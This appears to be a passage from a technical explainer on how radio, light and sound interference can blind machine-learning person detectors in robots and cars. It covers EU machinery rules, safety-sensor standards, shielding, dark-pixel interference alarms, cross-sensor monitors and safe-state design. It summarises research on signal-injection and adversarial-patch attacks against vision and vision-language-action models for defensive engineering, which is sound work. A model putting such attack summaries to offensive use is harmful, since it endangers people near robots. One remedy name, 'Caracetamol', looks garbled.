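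The third requirement is the most useful for people near a robot. A protective camera fails it if interference makes the camera miss a person without signalling a fault, because the camera has neither remained effective nor stopped the machine. But the Regulation sets no field strength, test or permitted miss rate, and leaves such details to technical standards. If the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet every objective in full, the Regulation requires the machine to come as close as possible.

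Another provision requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical data against accidental or intentional corruption. Read broadly, this covers a camera's pixels, but the surrounding text deals mainly with connected devices and changes to software, so a manufacturer could argue for a narrower reading. In January 2026, industry groups asked for a delay to the cybersecurity provisions, partly out of a similar concern that authorities might interpret some requirements differently, according to CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026).

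The Regulation puts safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning in its strictest category, which requires assessment by an independent body. Other devices that detect people are in a lower category, where a manufacturer can assess its own product if it follows suitable harmonised standards. Most learned person detectors stop learning before the manufacturer ships them, so a manufacturer could argue that its detector no longer evolves and belongs in the lower category.

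In July 2026 the European Union decided to add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including robustness and cybersecurity, to the Machinery Regulation, with effect by 2 August 2028. The regulation itself still applies from January 2027. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the AI affected includes vision systems that detect humans, and much will depend on the wording the European Commission chooses.

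### A certified scanner and a learned detector

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robot arms and the workplaces around them. The 2011 edition required designs that prevent expected electromagnetic interference from causing dangerous movement, and the revision added cybersecurity requirements. For the sensors that protect people, designers use other standards, mainly IEC 61496.

A safety scanner is a LiDAR that sweeps a flat plane, usually near the floor, and stops the machine when any object enters a set zone called the protective field. Under IEC 61496, a test laboratory places a cylinder, often 70 millimetres wide to represent a leg, in this field. One version of the cylinder is almost black because dark surfaces reflect the least light. The laboratory also checks whether the scanner still detects objects while lamps, flashing lights and another scanner of the same design shine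 at its receiver.

While the field is clear, the scanner keeps sending an "all clear" signal on two separate lines. The machine stops if either signal is lost, so a broken cable or failed sensor also stops it. The standard also covers electrical disturbances strong enough to upset the scanner. In that case, the scanner may stop the machine unnecessarily but must not leave it running with someone in the field. IEC 61000-6-7 (2014) has a similar rule for industrial safety equipment in general. Under strong disturbance, a safety function may fail only into a defined state, such as a stop.

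A learned detector has no standard test object like the black cylinder. Its result depends on clothing, posture, lighting and background, so a laboratory would need pictures of many people and a limit on how many the detector may miss. It also does not stop the machine by default. If interference hides a person, the detector gives the same output as it would for an empty floor.

IEC TS 62998 (2019) gives manufacturers a method for safety sensors that don't fit IEC 61496, including combinations of sensors. Manufacturers who use it must define what the sensor has to detect and under which environmental influences, then show that it does so reliably enough. Of the documents in the table, this comes closest to what a camera-based person detector needs. But the technical specification is voluntary, and manufacturers define much of the test themselves.

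Designers commonly require a robot's protective sensors to have less than one dangerous fault per million hours. For a scanner, engineers can calculate this rate from the failure rates of its parts, because the cylinder test covers detection separately. A manufacturer would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous miss to show from experience alone, at 95% confidence, that a learned detector dangerously misses a person less than once per million hours. A hundred robots working 20 hours a day would take about four years to accumulate those hours, most of which would include no strong interference.

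Scanners can miss a person who leans into an aisle above the scanning plane, and they stop for a cardboard box just as they would for a leg. Their certification doesn't cover someone deliberately flooding the receiver with light, as researchers have done with vehicle LiDARs.

### Why some methods start from hazards

A test at a fixed field strength is cheap and should give similar results in different laboratories, but it doesn't show whether a machine is safe at a particular site. In open space, a robot that works normally 8 metres from a transmitter will meet a field eight times as strong at 1 metre. A few hours of testing also can't prove that a dangerous failure will occur less than once per million hours.

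IEC 61000-1-2, a full standard since 2016, therefore begins with the harm a malfunction could cause. Engineers identify the functions that prevent that harm and work out which disturbances the machine may meet during its life, including after wear and repairs. They then choose protections and check them through both tests and analysis. For a robot that detects people, the engineers would have to work out which disturbances could make it miss someone and keep moving towards them, whether or not the field exceeds a standard test level.

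IEEE 1848 (2020) provides techniques for the design stage, such as checking data for errors and using two different technologies that one disturbance is unlikely to disrupt in the same way. These techniques are meant to keep the system safe even if a disturbance is stronger than anyone predicted.

IEC 61000-4-36, first published in 2014 and revised in 2020, provides a way to set test levels for deliberate interference, based on what equipment an attacker might plausibly have and how close they could get. A robot behind a fence that keeps strangers 20 metres away needs a lower test level than the same robot on a public pavement, where someone standing a metre away could produce a field about 20 times as strong with the same equipment.

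These methods depend heavily on judgement. Two teams may imagine different attackers or overlook different hazards, so their results are harder to compare than those of two tests at 30 volts per metre. A buyer can reasonably ask for both a fixed-level test and an analysis of the site.

### A warehouse robot near a transmitter

Suppose a warehouse robot travels at 1.5 metres per second. Its camera detects people so that the robot can slow down early, and a safety scanner near the floor can stop it. The operator installs a radio transmitter at the end of an aisle. Radio energy enters the camera cable and the image loses rows, so the detector misses a worker for two seconds while the robot travels 3 metres.

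If the robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs about 1.6 metres to stop. With a protective field somewhat longer than that, it should stop before it reaches a worker standing in the aisle. It may still hit a worker leaning in from a platform above the scanner's plane.

After the accident, each party could cite a different rule:

| Party | What it would cite | What that leaves open |
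|---|---|---|
| Transmitter supplier | EU Radio Equipment Directive | Whether a lawful signal disturbs a robot nearby |
| Camera supplier | IEC 61000-6-2, the general immunity standard for industrial equipment | Whether a picture the supplier considers acceptable is good enough for the detector |
| Robot manufacturer | EU machinery law, ISO 3691-4 for driverless industrial trucks, and IEC 61496 for the scanner | Whether people also depend on the camera |
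| Warehouse operator | EU rules on work equipment, and the robot's instructions | Whether the instructions mention transmitters |
| Security team, if someone placed the transmitter on purpose | The Machinery Regulation's rule on malicious attempts, and IEC 61000-4-36 | Whether anyone should have foreseen the attack |

ISO 10218 would matter only if the robot carried an arm. All five parties could have followed the rules they cite, but none specifically requires anyone to put a person in the camera's view, switch on the transmitter and count how often the detector misses that person.

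The European Union defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. Losing the camera increases the risk if the robot drives faster because its camera normally detects people early, or if the camera is meant to cover the space above the scanner's plane. In either case, the camera would have to remain effective or stop the robot. This weakens the manufacturer's best defence, which is that the camera only makes the robot more efficient while the scanner protects people.

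The Machinery Regulation also requires manufacturers to let users test safety functions where applicable, and to supply any special equipment and procedures needed. An operator could cite this requirement to ask for a test with a person-sized dummy in the aisle and the site's own transmitter switched on. If the manufacturer says the camera has no safety function, the operator can still write the test into the purchase contract. It would have to specify the dummy's positions, the distances and the number of misses allowed, because none of these rules sets these values for a learned detector.

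## Detecting interference and reaching a safe state

Designers can protect people from interference by keeping the energy out of the sensors, detecting it when it gets in, training the person-detection model to tolerate corrupted data, and comparing readings from different sensors. If the sensor data is still unreliable, the machine has to slow down or stop in a way that doesn't endanger anyone else.

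### Keeping the energy out

Shielding is a conductive layer around electronics or cables that reflects or absorbs radio energy. A shield rated at 40 decibels lets through one ten-thousandth of the power, or one hundredth of the field strength, so a field of 30 volts per metre outside becomes 0.3 inside. That is a large margin against accidental interference, but Jiang, Long and colleagues point out that an attacker can offset it by using 10,000 times the power.

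A camera also needs openings for its lens and cable, and these can weaken the shield (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024, *A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*). Wear may weaken it further. A cable that aged as badly as those in Huber Automotive's tests would lose at least half of a 40-decibel margin.

Filters block frequencies that a circuit doesn't need. They suit power lines better than fast camera links, which use a wide range of frequencies. A filter can't remove interference within that range without damaging the picture. A short piece of wire after the filter can still pick up interference, even if the filter is good.

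Optical fibre carries the picture as light, so radio energy can't enter through the data cable. Jiang, Long and colleagues rate fibre as highly robust, while they rate shielding and filtering as weak against a determined attacker. But fibre requires an expensive redesign, and the image sensor and its power supply remain electrical. They also found that most proposed hardware defences lack experimental validation, so a buyer should ask for detection results measured with the protection fitted.

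Soft mounts can protect a gyroscope or camera from sound and vibration, but they can also make some vibrations worse. For a simple mount with little damping, the share of the vibration that gets through is roughly:

1 / |1 − (*f*/*f*₀)²|

Here *f* is the frequency of the vibration and *f*₀ is the frequency at which the mount naturally bounces. At ten times *f*₀, only about 1% of the vibration gets through. Close to *f*₀, the mount amplifies the vibration, so a mount that blocks ultrasound could increase the blur from a slow engine. Damping limits this amplification but lets more high-frequency vibration through.

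A LiDAR can have an optical filter that admits only wavelengths close to its laser's. This removes most sunlight but not light from a similar LiDAR, so manufacturers also randomise the timing of the laser pulses. A camera needs the whole visible range, so a filter can block infrared light but not glare.

### Light-shielded pixels as an alarm

Many image sensors have a few columns of pixels under an opaque cover. The processor uses them to measure the sensor's dark level, which it subtracts from the picture. In September 2026 Zhang and colleagues showed that these pixels can also reveal radio interference. Light from the scene can't reach them, so their values should stay near a known level however bright the scene is. They share rows and circuits with the exposed pixels, so interference with the picture usually disturbs them too.

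The basic rule compares a shielded pixel's value *K* with a threshold *θ*:

- If *K* > *θ*, the system reports interference.
- If *K* ≤ *θ*, it does not.

Without interference, *K* consists only of noise. The designer sets *θ* high enough that noise rarely exceeds it. (The paper's formula for *θ*, read literally, would flag almost every normal pixel, apparently because it uses a small probability *ε* where 1 − *ε* is meant.)

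Suppose interference adds *δ* to the value, and let *N*(*x*) be the probability that the noise is no greater than *x*. The interference stays below the threshold in one row with probability *N*(*θ* − *δ*). If it has to alter *r* rows, the probability of escaping detection in all of them is:

*P* = *N*(*θ* − *δ*)ʳ

This is the basis of the paper's security guarantee, which assumes that the rows are approximately independent. If interference had, for example, a 90% chance of staying below the threshold in any one row, it would go undetected across 100 independent rows in about one frame in 38,000. But a burst of energy is likely to affect neighbouring rows in similar ways. If the 100 rows behaved like five independent groups, the interference would go undetected in 59% of frames.

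The researchers tested four image sensors connected to a Raspberry Pi. Users normally can't read the shielded pixels, so the researchers covered ordinary pixels with opaque material and used those instead. Interference raised the average standard deviation of the dark values from 1.5 to 40.4. This measure of spread worked well as an alarm even with a small sample of rows, so they used it to compare the sensors:

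| Sensor | Area under the curve | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| OV5647 | 0.996 | 0.027 |
| IMX219 | 0.980 | 0.042 |
| IMX708 | 0.992 | 0.009 |
| IMX378 | 0.991 | 0.012 |

The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen disturbed frame gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and missed interference are equally common. The paper's summary gives an area of up to 99.6% and an equal error rate "as low as 0.027", although two of the sensors had lower rates.

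The method reacted to interference too weak to cause clearly visible stripes, and it took about 0.14 milliseconds per frame on a Raspberry Pi. It needs no new hardware, but the sensor's manufacturer has to provide access to the shielded pixels or build the check into the firmware.

These results may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each sensor's threshold using the same images they used to measure the errors. They tested temperatures from 14 to 50°C, and a camera behind a windscreen can get hotter. The method also can't detect glare, which never reaches the shielded pixels, or blur from sound that moves the lens. CCD sensors would need separate tests.

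A further experiment connects the alarm to detection errors, using 90 street images in which interference had made at least one detector miss, invent or mislabel an object. Classifiers trained on narrow slices of these images recognised the interference almost perfectly, even from the dark pixels alone. However, the researchers cut each image into 100 slices before dividing the slices between training and testing, so slices from one image could appear in both.

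A camera's receiver may also provide a simpler warning by logging an error when it discards damaged rows. Software could then treat the frame as invalid, with almost no extra processing.

### False alarms at 30 frames a second

The error rate of 0.027 applies to whole frames. In the version that checks each row separately, a single row above the threshold flags the entire frame. At 30 frames a second, this rate produces about 0.8 false alarms a second, too many for any vehicle to brake for each one.

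The system could wait for several flagged frames in a row. If errors are independent, three in a row occur by chance at a rate of 0.027³ × 30 per second, or about once every 28 minutes. Five in a row would occur about once every 27 days. But waiting for five frames takes a sixth of a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.3 metres.

Zhang and colleagues also assume independent frames when they calculate the chance of interference escaping detection for a full second. Their result, 0.027³⁰ or about 10⁻⁴⁷, is far too low if errors persist across frames. A hot sensor or a noisy motor can affect hundreds of consecutive frames. If false alarms came in one-second blocks, the rate per frame would still be 0.027, but a block would begin about every 37 seconds, and waiting for three or even five flagged frames would not remove any of these blocks.

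The method missed 2.7% of disturbed frames, perhaps mostly at a few settings where the interference barely affected the dark pixels. At such a setting, the interference could likewise go unnoticed for as long as it lasted.

The equal error rate also describes performance at only one possible threshold. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more interference. To choose a threshold, a developer needs many hours of recordings from normal operation, including hot days and busy sites, and should count alarms per hour as well as per frame.

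### What retraining costs on clean images

A detector that tolerates damaged images can keep working without an alarm. In the stripe simulation study, Zhang and colleagues improved three detectors by retraining them on striped images. Faster R-CNN's mean average precision on striped images rose from 0.18 to 0.22. Extra training on undamaged images alone raised it to 0.20, so about half of that gain may not have come from the stripes.

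The researchers retrained each network on only 700 images. They don't report how the networks retrained on stripes performed on clean images, so any loss of accuracy in normal driving is unknown.

Other research suggests that training a detector to handle interference may make it worse on clean images. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) found that training on a mixture of clean and deliberately altered images significantly reduced performance on the clean ones, because learning from one kind of image often increased the error on the other. *Object Detectors in the Open Environment* (2024), a survey, describes the same trade-off. Those alterations were pixel changes calculated to fool a network, so the loss may differ for stripes or blur. The VLA models retrained on simulated camera interference lost little performance on clean images. Caracetamol, the remedy for emergency-light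 flare, left one detector with fewer very confident detections.

Another approach leaves the network unchanged and discards part of the damaged image. According to Zhang and colleagues, the lightweight defence explored in *Anti-ESIA* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) works this way and preserves at least about 80% of a model's original performance. The tests covered image classification, where the task is to name what a picture shows. Discarding part of an image is riskier when the task is to find every person, because someone may be in the discarded part.

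For any of these methods, a developer should report the share of people missed in clean images before and after the change.

### Comparing sensors, frames and the robot's own position

A safety monitor is a separate component that checks whether a system's output can be trusted and triggers a response if it can't. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) review such monitors in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. Some compare detections from two cameras to find objects that one has missed. Others look for objects that are detected in some frames but missing from others nearby. This second kind can flag a pedestrian who disappears from the detections while in the middle of a road, but not one the detector never found.

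According to the survey, published results for detection methods often conflict. In an earlier comparison, some of the same researchers found that several methods performed poorly despite good results in the original papers.

Sensors also disagree when nothing is wrong. If a camera and a LiDAR each miss 5% of people independently, exactly one of them misses the person in 9.5% of encounters, and a machine that made an emergency stop at every disagreement would stop that often. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a study of mirrors that mislead LiDAR, describes a more dangerous mistake, in which a simple consistency check can discard a real obstacle as false because the LiDAR detected it but the camera missed it in the dark. A disagreement should therefore make the machine more cautious but should not by itself delete a detection.

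Sensors can also agree on a false reading. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) simulated false camera and LiDAR data that matched in position, which made a fusion network detect nonexistent objects in 85.5% of tests on 400 recorded street scenes. The attack did not hide people. Because it was simulated, it also avoided the difficulty of physically aligning two sources of interference, and accidental interference would be very unlikely to align by chance.

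A robot can also check its camera image against the position of its own body. Wang, Xu and Li (2026) developed such a check in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, released in November. The robot's joint sensors indicate where its arm should appear in the image. If the model's visual features place the arm somewhere else, the software raises an alarm and masks the suspicious area.

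In a physical test with a printed patch, the robot completed its task in 5 of 20 trials without the defence and 16 of 20 with it. The defence made little difference when the images were undisturbed. In simulation, the success rate fell by up to three percentage points or rose by up to two, depending on the model and tasks.

These tests covered printed patches, an added image of a second robot arm, and natural changes in lighting and background, but not radio, sound or light interference with the sensor, so they are not evidence of protection against it. The check also verifies only that the model recognises the robot's own arm, so a stripe that hid a worker's hand but left the arm recognisable might not trigger it.

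### Choosing a safe state

Once a monitor raises an alarm, the machine needs to reach a safe state, in which it is unlikely to hurt anyone. Ferreira and colleagues note that most research on monitors doesn't cover what the machine should do after the alarm. The usual responses are to brake hard or hand control to a person. Emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway, and a handover is hazardous when that person has to react quickly. Switching to a simpler controller is often difficult because that controller still has to know where people are.

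Stopping protects a person ahead of the machine, but it can endanger the people behind, beneath or inside it. The table gives starting points for a risk assessment.

| Machine | Danger of an immediate stop | Possible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Car in a city | A vehicle behind may hit it | Slow down at once, and brake harder if any sensor detects a person |
| Car on a motorway | A high-speed collision from behind, or passengers stranded in a traffic lane | Slow gradually with hazard lights on, and leave the lane if working sensors show that this is safe |
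| Forklift or arm with a raised load | The load may swing or fall | Stop smoothly and keep the load securely held |
| Warehouse robot | It may block an escape route | Stop, and allow staff to move it by hand |
| Walking humanoid | It may fall on someone if its motors lose power | Move into a stable stance before switching off |

The manoeuvre to a safe state must not depend on the disturbed sensor, or on any sensor that shares its cable route or power supply. A car that pulls onto the hard shoulder using a blinded camera may hit someone standing there.

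A machine can often slow to a speed that its remaining sensors can support. Suppose interference disables a car's camera, and its LiDAR still reliably detects people up to 15 metres away. With a reaction time *t* of 0.5 seconds and braking *a* of 8 metres per second squared, the highest speed *v* at which it can stop in that distance satisfies:

*vt* + *v*²/2*a* = 15

If the LiDAR can detect a person only within 15 metres, the car can travel at up to 12 metres per second (43 km/h) and still stop in time. On a wet road, where it might brake only half as hard, the limit is about 33 km/h. Engineers would have to measure the 15-metre range during interference, because the LiDAR's normal range may no longer apply.

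Before the machine slows down, the planner can also treat a flagged frame as missing data, so that an empty list of objects doesn't count as evidence of an empty road. The tracker would then keep pedestrians it had already detected, with growing uncertainty about their positions. This does little harm if the alarm is false, and may prevent the machine from accelerating towards someone if the alarm is real. It doesn't protect a person who arrives during the interference, so the machine still has to slow down if the alarms continue.

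### When people switch the monitor off

Operators will be tempted to disable a monitor that frequently stops a machine for no apparent reason. With one false alarm every 28 minutes, a robot would stop about 21 times in a ten-hour shift. If real interference occurred once in 100 operating hours, there would be more than 200 false alarms for each real one, and staff would have good reason to assume that the next alarm was false.

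Ferreira and colleagues list high availability as a requirement for a monitor, along with preventing dangerous states and running fast enough. A graded response makes false alarms less disruptive. The robot could slow down for a second after a brief alarm, and stop if the alarm lasts or there is another sign of trouble, such as errors on the camera link. The designer would have to check that the slower speed is safe for people already close to the robot.

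If a robot restarts as soon as one frame looks normal, intermittent interference can make it lurch forward repeatedly. Waiting for several seconds of normal data prevents this but makes each stop longer. The wait also lets someone with a source of interference keep the robot stationary. That is usually safer than letting it move blindly, but it may be unacceptable for an ambulance or a robot blocking an exit.

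Before buying a monitor, an operator can ask how many false alarms it raised per operating hour at a comparable site, and how many real disturbances it detected in tests with people in view. The machine should save the raw sensor data from a few seconds before and after each alarm so that engineers can find and correct the cause of repeated false alarms. Staff then have less reason to switch the monitor off.
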